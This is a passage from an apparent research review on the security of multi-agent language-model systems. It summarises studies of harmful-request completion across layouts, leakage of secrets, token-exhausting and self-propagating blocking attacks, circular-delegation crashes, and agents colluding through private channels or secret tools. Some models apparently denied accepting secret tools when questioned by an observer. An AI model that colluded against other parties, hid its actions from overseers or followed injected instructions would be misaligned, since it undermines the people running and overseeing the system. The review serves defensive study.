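This accounts for the specialists but not for the orchestrator, which reads the whole request in all of these star designs. In browser tasks, the system refused at the planning stage 82 to 94 percent of the time with one executor, but only 40 to 45 percent of the time with specialists. A likely reason is that, with specialists, the orchestrator's prompt asks it to analyse the page and choose which agent to dispatch next, which focuses the model on the next click. If that is right, having the orchestrator assess the whole request before dividing it could reverse much of this drop in refusals, though the study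 did not test this.

The extra checkpoints had some effect in code generation, where refusals by agents that had received part of the work rose from 2.5 percent to between 32 and 39 percent. This increase did not make up for the drop in refusals at the planning stage, from 84 percent to between 14 and 26 percent.

### Star, chain and mesh

With four specialists and private memory, GPT-4o completed these shares of the harmful tasks:

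| Layout | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, for comparison | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star layout was the riskiest of the three in browser tasks and the safest in the other two environments. In code generation, the chain ran from design to coding, review and testing, and only 8 percent of requests were refused at the planning stage. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this order resembles normal engineering work, so a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents.

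The mesh refused 78 percent of harmful requests in browser tasks at the planning stage, but it completed only 81 percent of the legitimate tasks, compared with 98 percent for the star. The paper calls the mesh's 7 percent the lowest rate of any multi-agent design in browser tasks, but its results for a single executor are lower, at 3 to 5 percent.

Hagag and colleagues think the mesh was safer because every agent in it knows the goal. Their comparison can't establish this, because the star also has a fifth agent, the orchestrator, and the agents' instructions change with the layout. The memory tests also give some reason to doubt the explanation. When every agent in the browser star could read the full history of actions and reasoning, which would normally reveal the goal, the rate of harmful completion went from 31 to 33 percent. Knowing the goal does not seem to be enough to prevent harmful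 completion if an agent's job is to carry out one click.

### Private and shared memory

Moving from private to fully shared memory had modest and inconsistent effects on GPT-4o. In code generation, the rate of harmful completion rose from 17.5 to 23.8 percent in the star layout and fell from 20.6 to 15.0 percent in the mesh. In desktop tasks, it did not change in the star and rose from 13.6 to 18.2 percent in the mesh, a difference of two tasks. In browser tasks, it changed by one or two percentage points in both layouts.

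Shared memory raised the mesh's completion of legitimate browser tasks from 81 to 98 percent, while its completion of harmful tasks went from 7 to 8 percent. With shared memory, the mesh matched the star with four specialists on legitimate tasks and completed harmful tasks at about a quarter of the star's rate. The result comes from one model and 42 legitimate tasks, but it suggests that designers don't always have to give up performance for safety.

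Shared memory has another risk that these tests could not show, because nobody planted anything in it. Once agents have copied an attacker's text into shared notes, deleting the original email does not remove the copies. Yang and colleagues observe that recovering from an attack means finding everything derived from the planted text, revoking any authority agents gained through it and repairing the stored data. They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention.

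### Differences between models

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of design. Hagag and colleagues ran six models on the browser tasks, three on the desktop tasks and two on code generation. These are the shares of harmful browser tasks that each model completed:

| Model | One agent | Two specialists | Three specialists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
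| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 27% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 34% | 37% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 39% | 35% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL looked equally safe alone and also behaved alike in a group. But a model that fails 10 percent of the time on its own can fail about 40 percent of the time after a redesign.

GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, never completed more than 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks in any design, and its highest rate in code generation was 1.2 percent, in the chain. But it took some harmful actions without completing the task in 25 percent of browser tasks when one executor received a detailed plan, compared with 3 percent when it worked alone. On the desktop, it completed 11 percent of harmful tasks alone, 16 percent with one executor and 7 percent with four specialists. GPT-5.4 could do 42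 percent of the legitimate desktop tasks alone, so its desktop results are more informative than GPT-4o's, but the difference between 11 and 16 percent is only two tasks.

The effect of the layout also varied between models. In browser tasks, the star was the riskiest layout for Qwen3-VL, at 37 percent compared with 20 and 21 percent for the other two. For Llama 70B, the star and mesh were about equally risky, and the chain was safer.

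### Performance as a guide to security

A company that compares designs only on ordinary work will learn little about their security. In browser tasks, GPT-4o completed more legitimate tasks with specialists than alone, so the company would probably choose the design with specialists, which is three to four times as likely as the single agent to complete a harmful request. In code generation, two specialists did worse than one agent on both legitimate tasks and security.

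Hagag and colleagues conclude that performance is no indication of security, but their tables support a slightly weaker claim, that the relationship is too unreliable to replace a security test. Across the 13 designs, the correlation between the share of legitimate tasks that GPT-4o completed and the share of harmful ones is about 0.5 in browser tasks and −0.2 in code generation. The browser result makes some sense, since a more capable system is also more capable of harm.

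Across all three environments, 27 of GPT-4o's 36 multi-agent results were worse than the single agent's, seven were better and two were equal. This is good evidence that division often makes a system easier for a malicious user to misuse. It is much weaker evidence about planted emails, where the user is honest and the attacker reaches only the agents that read outside text. Division could help there by keeping those agents away from powerful tools, though Naik and colleagues found that adding an orchestrator can make a planted instruction succeed more often. Hagag and colleagues also did not include a reference monitor or any other check on actions.

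### How false information and secrets spread

Other studies assume that the attacker already controls one agent and measure how far the damage spreads. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six GPT-4o-mini agents in five layouts. One agent argued for a wrong answer in every round, and the researchers measured how often the other five were right after ten rounds. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied leaks of private information. One agent held a document with private details, and another tried to obtain them by presenting its questions as part of the shared task. The researchers measured the share of private details it recovered.

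The two studies use "star" differently. In NetSafe's star, the outer agents also have links to their neighbours, so it is the same layout that Liu and colleagues call a star-ring. The table matches the layouts by their actual links, with six agents in each.

| Layout | Facts judged correctly (Yu) | Maths answers correct (Yu) | Details leaked, Llama-3.1-70B (Liu) | Details leaked, GPT-4o-mini (Liu) |
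|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.2% | 83.7% | 13.0% | 4.1% |
| Tree | 75.0% | 83.0% | 15.1% | 5.3% |
| Ring | 78.2% | 83.9% | 17.0% | 3.7% |
| Star | not tested | not tested | 23.2% | 4.1% |
| Star with linked outer agents | 66.8% | 84.8% | 23.6% | 3.2% |
| All agents linked | 80.4% | 85.8% | 25.3% | 4.3% |

Yu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that systems with fewer links are safer. The chain did best on facts, but the fully linked layout came second on facts and first on maths. The results fit the conclusion better when there are more attackers. With five attackers, the fully linked layout's accuracy on maths was 44 percent, down from 89 percent with none.

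The attacker's position also complicates the comparison. The centrality values that Yu and colleagues publish match an attacker at the hub of the star, its most influential position, and at the end of the chain, its least influential. Some of the gap between 67 and 84 percent therefore probably comes from this difference in position.

Liu and colleagues avoided this by testing many positions. Their results suggest that layout matters mainly because it sets the distance between the attacker and the secret. In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, the agent at one end of a six-agent chain held the secret. An attacker next to it recovered 22 percent of the details, one three links away recovered 6 percent, and one at the far end recovered 1 percent. Between direct neighbours, a chain leaked about as much as a fully linked group. In a star, details leaked about twice as often between the hub and an outer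 agent as between two outer agents.

DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a similar pattern to Llama, with the fully linked layout leaking most. The two GPT models leaked far less, and their rankings of the layouts were unstable. With six agents, GPT-4o-mini leaked most in the tree, one of the safest layouts for Llama. Llama readily leaked dates and places but almost never leaked social security or credit card numbers.

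### Where the studies disagree

The later paper *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) agrees with NetSafe that sparse links limit the spread of unsupported claims and that denser links give the claims more routes. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for biased decisions. They tested models from the Qwen and Gemma families on three prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would return to hospital. In selected rounds they replaced an agent's answer with a biased one, then compared the system's decisions with those from a run without the replacement. Decisions changed most in the chain and the ring and least in the densely linked layouts. In the star, replacing the hub's answer had a larger effect than replacing an outer agent's.

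The difference in the attacks may explain the conflict. NetSafe's attacker argues its case in every round. In the test by Chataigner and colleagues, the corrupted agent answers normally in the other rounds, so honest neighbours can correct the error. A single bad answer makes up much of what an agent in a chain knows, because it hears from only one or two others, while an agent with five neighbours also hears four good answers. Chataigner and colleagues also count any changed decision, including those that move away from the injected bias.

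More links therefore spread both errors and corrections, and whether they help depends on how easily the honest agents can recognise the error. That would explain why the fully linked group did best on maths, where an agent can check the working. It also fits NetSafe's finding that prejudiced statements hardly spread and that the honest agents identified them correctly at least 99.6 percent of the time in every layout. But when an attacker is after secrets, extra links can only help the attacker, because the other agents cannot take back a leaked detail.

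*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured how a harmless codeword spread through six popular toolkits, but it tested each toolkit with only one layout, so differences in the results could come from the toolkit or the layout. No study in this group gave the agents tools that could move money or delete files. The studies show how beliefs and secrets spread between agents, but not what a compromised agent can get the others to do.

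Longer routes may lose planted text, but they may also lose legitimate instructions, such as a user's request not to pay an invoice before Friday. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracked marked pieces of information through several layouts. On GPT-4.1 mini, 96 to 100 percent of them survived when agents could write to each other directly, compared with 78 percent in a branching tree and 50 percent where several branches merged into one agent.

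The findings on distance and on the hub are the most useful for the invoice system. The mail agent and the payments agent are two links apart, with the orchestrator between them. A direct link would remove the one place where software can inspect everything that passes between them. However, anyone who controls the orchestrator can reach both agents, so it needs the most protection from outside text. This is another reason to restrict the mail agent's reports to fixed fields.

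## Limits on tokens, calls, time and other resources

Even without causing a transfer, a planted email can cost the company money by making the mail agent search the inbox over and over. The company pays its model provider for each search, and the invoices go unprocessed in the meantime. The searches are all within the agent's permissions, so a limit on tools or delegation wouldn't stop them.

Security researchers call this kind of attack "denial of wallet". Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied a version in which the attacker controls only the results of a tool that the agent already uses. Agents usually send the history of a task back to the model with every call, so the company pays for a long result again at each later step. If the first prompt has P tokens and each result adds T tokens, then N calls process this many input tokens in total:

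N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

With an initial prompt of P = 1,000 tokens and T = 2,000 tokens added after each call, ten calls process 100,000 tokens in total and twenty calls process 400,000. An attacker can therefore increase the total by making results longer, and increase it faster by also getting the model to make more calls.

In 243 runs on six families of models, the total input was up to 14,293 times the input of the first call. At list prices, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive harmless one. A company would mainly notice this cost if thousands of sessions were attacked.

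### What each limit bounds

| Limit | Attack it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Exhaustion of money or capacity through any mix of model calls | An attacker can use up the allowance and stop honest work |
| Model calls | Endless loops | A few calls with very long inputs can still cost a lot |
| Tool calls | Endless loops and repeated actions | The first harmful call goes through |
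| Duration | Loops and stalled tools that occupy capacity | Agents working in parallel can spend a lot quickly |
| Result size | Exhaustion through one oversized tool result | Many small results add up |
| Spending | Exhaustion of money across models with different prices | A check made after each call lets one call exceed the limit |
| Number of sub-agents | Spread to newly started agents, and the cost of running them | Existing agents can still pass the attack on |

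Developers sometimes treat a limit on steps as a limit on spending. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 reports of agents that overran their budgets, mostly because of software faults rather than attacks. Khan then tested several common limits against a cap of about half a cent. With step limits, agents could still overshoot by up to 1,395 percent of the cap, because these limits don't account for the length of each step. Tools that added up the cost after each call did better, but they still allowed the call that exceeded the cap. To prevent that, the software must reserve the highest possible cost of a call before making the call.

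Limits on what an agent keeps in its history can make its task fail. Zhang and colleagues deleted old tool results in twelve tasks that depended on them, and only two succeeded. When software compressed the results instead, ten succeeded with one model provider and eleven with another. They also combined four limits, on prompt size, context growth, further tool calls and total spending. Together, these limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay, where the attacker could not adapt. In a smaller live test, they blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 harmless tasks finish.

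Resource limits seem to be rare in public tool servers. Zhang and colleagues read the code of 95 randomly chosen projects that connect agents to tools and found a relevant safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. But they argue that the application running the agent should enforce these limits, so the count is weak evidence of how well those applications protect themselves.

### Bounded Autonomy

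In November 2026, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, described a defence that combines most of these limits. It works as follows:

1. Before the task starts, trusted software called the host sets out a fixed list of authorised subtasks. For each one it specifies the allowed tools, the subtasks that must come first and a test for completion. The agent can change its plan within a subtask but cannot add new subtasks.
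2. A subtask becomes available only when the host has confirmed that the earlier ones are complete. The host checks the company's own records, such as the status of an order, and gives no weight to the agent's claim that it has finished.
3. The host then opens a token account for the subtask. It sets the amount from what similar harmless tasks needed, using the 95th percentile and a correction for prediction errors. Each subtask gets this money only once, even if the agent retries, restarts or changes its name.
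4. Every call to a model or tool passes through a gateway. Before a model call, the gateway reserves the input tokens plus the maximum output. After the call, it charges the account for the actual usage, which it takes from the provider's records, and releases the rest of the reservation.
5. If the account runs out or the gateway detects a loop, the host suspends the subtask. It may resume the subtask with tokens from a recovery pool, which holds 10 percent of the total budget. All subtasks share this pool, and the whole task gets at most three recovery attempts.

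The gateway also allows at most 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds per task. These are all design-level constraints, although the token limit depends on the provider enforcing the maximum output. Khan points out that some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover, so a call to one of them could cost more than the gateway reserved.

Reserving the maximum output for each call can block calls that would have fit within the budget. Suppose a subtask has 20,000 tokens left and its next call has 6,000 tokens of input and a maximum output of 16,000. The gateway refuses the call because it might use 22,000 tokens, even if the model would have answered in 500 tokens.

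Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 simulated customer-service and similar tasks, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The baseline agent had the same list of subtasks but no completion checks, token accounts, gateway or recovery pool. Three attacks worked through the agent's ordinary tool use. The first added 128 KiB of useless text to the context up to four times, the second placed up to 512 KiB of text in one tool result, and the third returned up to four false timeout errors. These are the results for Qwen with each attack at its strongest:

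| Attack | Tokens per task, baseline | Tokens per task, Bounded Autonomy | Change in tokens | Change in share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | +0.2% | none |
| Useless text in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | −14 points |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −76.9% | −3 points |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | +5 points |

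DeepSeek showed a similar pattern, with reductions of about 14, 74 and 8 percent. It completed fewer tasks than the baseline under the strongest context and timeout attacks.

A simple limit on the size of tool results might have achieved much of the 77 percent reduction, but the study had no baseline with such a limit. The 5 percent reduction probably understates the benefit against loops, because this attack stopped by itself after four errors. If an attacker kept returning errors, an agent with no limits could keep spending indefinitely.

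Averaged over all attack strengths, Qwen completed 55 to 64 percent of the tasks with the recovery pool and 21 to 31 percent without it. The token accounts alone would have reduced token use mostly by leaving work unfinished.

The defence had little effect on legitimate tasks overall. With no attack, Qwen completed 76 percent of tasks with or without the defence, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 83 to 86 percent with it. Completion rates rose for some kinds of task and fell for others. For example, Qwen completed 64 percent of the retail tasks with the defence and 69 percent without it, a difference of only two tasks.

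These tests used one agent with tools. Each subtask could in principle go to a different agent, but the study doesn't show whether the accounts would then stop a hijacked agent from disrupting the others. The method also needs a list of subtasks in advance, so it suits repeated work, such as paying invoices, much better than open-ended requests.

### One shared budget or several separate ones

Suppose the invoice system is limited to 100,000 tokens a week. In a normal week, the mail agent needs 30,000, the orchestrator 20,000 and the payments agent 30,000. The company could let all three share the 100,000 tokens, or it could give them separate limits of 35,000, 25,000 and 40,000.

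| Situation | Shared pool | Separate accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal week | All the work finishes | All the work finishes |
| A planted email puts the mail agent in a loop | The mail agent can use everything that is left, so the others stop too | The mail agent stops at 35,000 and the others keep 65,000 |
| Honest busy week, when the mail agent needs 45,000 | All the work finishes, using 95,000 | The mail agent stops at 35,000, although the company has enough tokens in total |

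Separate token accounts limit the loss from an attack, but the task may still fail. Even with its tokens intact, the payments agent can't pay this week's invoices if the mail agent never sends the list. It can only continue with work that doesn't depend on the mail agent.

A compromise is to guarantee each agent its normal amount and keep the remaining 20,000 tokens as a common reserve. The busy mail agent would then take 15,000 from the reserve and finish. A looping mail agent would use its own 30,000 and the whole reserve, but the other two agents would still have the 50,000 they normally need. This works well as long as the company can predict normal use and the attack doesn't come in a busy week.

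The flexibility of a shared pool also matters when researchers compare designs. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which studies performance rather than security, gives its agents a shared pool with reservations and describes this as more generous to multi-agent systems than an equal split.

Shared budgets are also easier to implement wrongly. If two agents check the pool at the same moment, each may see 10,000 tokens available and spend 8,000. When Khan reproduced this fault with agents drawing on one budget at the same time, they overspent in all 30 runs. Three corrected versions, including one that locked the budget during each check, each ran 30 times without overspending.

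When an agent starts helpers, their budgets need a stricter rule than their permissions do. Under capability attenuation, a payments agent can give ten helpers the same permission to pay Chen. If it also gave each of them its own budget of 10,000 tokens, the ten could spend 100,000. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting agents' resources, therefore applies a conservation rule. If the parent has a budget R and the helpers receive R₁, R₂ and so on, then:

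R₁ + R₂ + … ≤ R

This means a hijacked agent can't get more computation by starting a thousand helpers. According to *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), *Agent Contracts* reported no violations of the rule in a three-agent system that worked on 50 topics. But the *Agent Contracts* software checks spending between actions, so a single call can still exceed the budget.

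### Blocking that spreads between agents

Yang and colleagues describe the evidence on resource attacks that depend on interaction between agents as sparse, and cite one study as direct evidence, *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025). The CORBA attack gives one agent an instruction that makes it repeat a useless response and pass the instruction to its neighbours. The neighbours do the same, so the attack can reach every agent connected to the first, directly or through other agents.

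Zhou and colleagues tested it on AutoGen and a similar toolkit, Camel, with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They measured the share of agents that became blocked and compared CORBA with a simpler instruction to repeat an action and tell others to do so. The ranges cover the four models:

| Layout | Agents blocked by CORBA | Agents blocked by the simpler attack |
|---|---|---|
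| Chain | 78–88% | 43–45% |
| Ring | 85–98% | 47–57% |
| Tree | 57–92% | 37–52% |
| Star | 92–98% | 72–82% |
| Random links | 67–75% | 32–57% |

CORBA spread further than the simpler attack in every layout, though not in every test. In a test of five GPT-3.5-turbo agents in AutoGen that could all see each other's messages, CORBA blocked 22 percent of the agents, while the simpler attack blocked 74 percent.

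These experiments show loss of service more clearly than loss of money, because they counted blocked agents rather than tokens. The main experiments also had no budget limit. A token cap would stop the waste, but a blocked agent is useless even with plenty of tokens left. A turn limit would have to be very tight, because the attack peaked in the star topology after about four turns, and most useful collaboration takes longer.

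*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) reproduced an adapted version of the CORBA attack in a system of agents that recommend products. More connections generally helped the attack spread, with some exceptions.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) tested a different kind of loop on newer models. A shopping agent visited a web page with instructions to involve a second agent, and that agent visited another page with instructions to hand the task back. The first agent was still waiting for an answer, so the toolkit, CrewAI, could not resolve the circular delegation and the run crashed. A single agent can't fail this way because it has no other agent to delegate to.

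Each model had 12 trials per condition. With ordinary prompts, the attack crashed every run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83 percent on GPT-5.2 and 58 percent on GPT-5.4. It never succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually recognised the request as suspicious and warned the user. Adding security instructions to the prompts lowered the rate to 8 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only to 67 percent on GPT-5.2 and 42 percent on GPT-5.4.

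Each agent had a budget in these tests, but the budgets didn't prevent the crash because the unanswered request between the agents caused it. It would be better for the software to refuse any delegation to an agent that is still waiting for the sender's answer. Malla and Siby tested only changes to prompts and a reasoning mode, but they also conclude that such systems need controls outside the model.

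### Whether resource limits reduce prompt injection

Resource limits clearly reduce the damage from some injections. The attacks on Bounded Autonomy, for example, were injected through tool results and the agent's context and were meant to waste tokens. The case for limits is much weaker when the goal is theft or sabotage, because one harmful call fits within almost any budget. A fraudulent payment takes one call to the transfer tool and no more tokens than a real one.

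A cap can limit how often harm occurs. If a payments agent may make only five transfers a week, an attacker can steal at most five payments a week. But fraudulent payments also count toward the cap, so they may prevent the agent from making legitimate ones.

Limits could also help when an attack needs many attempts. If a planted instruction works once in 100 independent tries, limiting an agent to ten tries instead of 100 would cut the attack's chance of succeeding from 63 percent to 10 percent. But this protection disappears if the limit resets with every task. In the database attack by Naik and colleagues, the planted text stayed in place and could act on each new query. A limit would have to count attempts across tasks and users, which would also restrict ordinary queries.

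None of these studies varied a budget and measured how often an injected instruction caused its first harmful act, or how often agents colluded. The claim that resource limits reduce either one therefore rests on reasoning, not experiments. A direct test would keep the attacks and the model fixed, change only the number of calls allowed, and count both harmful acts and legitimate tasks completed.

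A badly designed budget could make injection easier. Yang and colleagues note that interference with resources can weaken a system's monitoring. If the model that approves payments shares a budget with the mail agent, an attacker could exhaust that budget before a false payment reaches the model. The approving model therefore needs its own budget, and the software should refuse any payment the model could not check.

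## Whether design-level constraints prevent collusion

Requiring two agents to approve each large payment adds little protection if the two work together. Researchers use "collusion" for at least three different situations, and a constraint that prevents one may have no effect on the others.

| Situation | Example in the invoice system | Constraints that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pool permissions that neither could misuse alone | One agent reads confidential contracts and passes them to another that can send email outside the company | Data-flow rules that cover the whole group, or no link between the two agents |
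| Agents coordinate for their own reward | Two agents that the company scores on cleared invoices wave through each other's work | No private channels, less information about each other's choices, and penalties |
| Agents behave alike because they share a model, without any agreement | Two approvers separately accept the same false invoice | Different information or checking methods for each agent |

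### Pooled permissions

Phone apps are the standard example of how collusion can get around permission limits. Android, Google's phone operating system, runs each app in its own compartment and grants permissions to each app separately. Ji and colleagues describe one app that can read the user's Gmail credentials and another that can use the internet. Neither app could steal the credentials alone, but if the first passes them to the second, the second can send them off the phone.

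Let P(X) be the set of permissions that app X holds. The danger exists when three conditions hold together:

- P(data app) contains "read credentials" but not "use the internet"
- P(network app) contains "use the internet" but not "read credentials"
- the data app can pass information to the network app

A review of either colluding app by itself would find nothing wrong. *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* (2016) points out that Android also does not check whether an app that reaches a protected resource through another app has itself requested permission to use it. Unlike a confused deputy, colluding apps are both built to cooperate, so making the app that holds the data check requests more strictly would not stop them.

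In *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming*, Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe a tool that extracts each app's access to protected resources and its communication with other apps, then uses logical rules to identify sets of apps that could collude. Slower analysis can then focus on those sets. They ran the tool on more than 50,000 real apps and found a large group that did coordinate. The same software development kit had put the same malicious code into all of them, so the coordination didn't require any agreement between the apps' developers.

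A company could run the same check on its agents much more easily, because ten agents form only 45 pairs, while 50,000 apps form about 1.25 billion. But agents usually need to talk to each other, so the check may flag many pairs that the company can't separate. For those pairs, the company needs rules about what may pass between the agents.

Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, can block a forbidden path whether or not the agents on it cooperate willingly. However, under its threat model, agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to, and Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* assumes that the attacker controls a single participant. Neither paper's tests cover two agents that both try to get around the rules. Even so, this is the form of collusion that design-level constraints handle best, because software can compare permissions and data flows without judging what the agents intend.

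### Measuring coordination for reward

Coordination for reward is harder to detect because every individual action may be allowed. Two agents that split up a list of tasks might be avoiding duplicate work or leaving the hard tasks to everyone else. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how well the group should have done.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, used cooperative tasks in which a formula scores the group's result. In one of them, agents acting for software engineers discuss a list of tickets and then each claim one. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have received, given what the others chose, minus the reward it did receive. For a suspected coalition, the main measure is:

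coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

If the coalition's members fall short of their best outcome by 2 points on average and the others fall short of theirs by 5, the coalition's advantage is 3 points. A language model also reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

The paper defines unprompted collusion by comparing an agent's instructions with its behaviour. Let F_n be the group's objective and F_c the coalition's. An agent acts as if it were maximising a mixture of the two:

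(1 − λ)·F_n + λ·F_c

λ_spec is the weight that the prompts instruct an agent to place on the coalition's objective, and λ_emp is the weight the agent appears to place on it, judging by its messages and actions. Collusion is unprompted when λ_spec = 0 and λ_emp > 0. The researchers cannot observe λ_emp directly, so they infer it from the advantage and the message ratings.

### Private channels, layout and powerful roles

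In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one, with no hint in their prompts that they should collude. They tested each of 19 models with and without the channel, on the same ten versions of the task. With the channel, the message rating rose by 0.51 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on what the agents did.

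The paper's summary states that most models show a propensity to collude. This claim rests partly on an increased advantage in 11 of 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce. One published message from this condition also reads like ordinary teamwork, with an agent claiming a high-priority task that suits its skills and suggesting that its partner take another to avoid duplication. A follow-up on GPT-4.1-mini found a higher advantage across 50 versions of the task, but the researchers picked that model because its effect had looked large in the first ten.

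When the prompts told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. A private channel therefore seems much more dangerous when agents have a reason to use it against the others.

The evidence on layout is weaker. For three models, coalitions with such instructions had an average regret of 6.6 to 8.2 in a star, 4.3 to 4.9 in a fully linked layout and 2.2 to 4.3 in a random layout. Colluders did worst in the star, but these figures leave out the other agents, so the star may make coordination harder for everyone. Each average also comes from five runs, with individual results between 0 and 20. When each colluder spread a different false claim, agents in the star and the fully linked layout often rejected the claims because they could check them with agents at most two links away.

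An agent's role had a clearer effect. In a simulated hospital, one agent distributed supplies that every department needed. With honest agents, the whole system's regret was about 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions that set out to do damage raised it to between 0.16 and 0.30 if they included the supply agent. When they didn't, regret was 0.13 to 0.20 on two GPT models and only 0.07 on Kimi-K2. Narrow permissions did not stop these agents from colluding, but they limited the damage.

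Nakamura and colleagues also tested two remedies. In the first, a model read the private channel and reported any coalition on the public one. This cut the advantage of agents instructed to collude from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs, but monitoring message content does not establish that agents are independent. Colluders were also lying about one agent's availability, so the second remedy gave all agents a trusted record of it. Acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none. The trusted record is more dependable because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a conspiracy.

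### Agents that choose a secret advantage

Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a private channel, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, asked whether agents would choose to have one. Their agents played a four-player bluffing card game. Before play, the researchers offered an agent either a secret communication channel or secret strategic hints. In the standard offer, they told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and that the agent was free to refuse. If the agent accepted, it picked a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

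The researchers tested twelve models and later added four newer ones. These are the shares of offers that each accepted:

| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Hints, "unfair" | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models (Mistral 7B, Mixtral, four Llama 3 and 3.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
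| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models refused the openly unfair offers more often, but every model that refused them accepted the same tools about half the time or more when the wording was neutral. An attacker would have no reason to call a tool unfair, so the neutral columns are the better guide to security.

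A card game about bluffing may exaggerate the problem, because players could reasonably treat a tool offered by the game's designer as part of the rules. Zeng and Rudzicz partly tested this. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, acceptance of the channel fell from 100 to 52 percent for GPT-4.1 and to zero for Qwen2.5-7B, but it stayed at 96 percent or more for the other eight models that had accepted before. Removing the instruction to maximise points made no difference to the open models, but it cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints to 14 percent and left its acceptance of the channel at 100 percent.

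Four small open models then played with the tools. Once two of them had the channel, the rate at which they challenged other players' claims fell from 97.6 to 30.7 percent, and about three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. Their average score per game rose from 10 to 32 points.

Requiring both partners to consent blocked many alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, which always refused, so only 3 percent of the offers led to an alliance. This protection depends on at least one model in the group refusing. If the software provides no private channel and rejects unapproved tools, the agents never have to choose whether to collude.

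The system should also keep its own record of which tools agents accept. In a further test, an observer asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool. When the observer could see only their answers, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it and the two GPT models sometimes did. Denials almost disappeared when the observer could check the record.

### Fines and suspensions in a simulated market

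Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues studied this in *Institutional AI* (2026), using a simulated market with two firms and two products. In each round, each firm's agent chose how much of each product to make, and the price of a product fell as total output rose. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw the prices, quantities and market shares of the last 30 rounds and kept notes on their plans. Under such conditions, firms can come to divide the market, each dominating a different product.

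The researchers measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's sales were. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms sell equal amounts and 1 when one firm sells everything. They compared both measures with the levels expected if the firms competed independently, and graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

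They ran six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15 times each, for 90 runs per condition:

| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Enforced rules with sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

In the enforced condition, monitoring software used fixed thresholds, without a language model, to check the public market data for signs such as high concentration, strong specialisation and simultaneous changes in output. A firm that triggered the software received a warning first, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension that forced its production to zero. Firms could regain good standing by returning to competitive behaviour.

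The theory behind this is a simple deterrence condition:

p·S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra $300 and the software catches it half the time, the sanction must cost the firm at least $600 to offset the gain.

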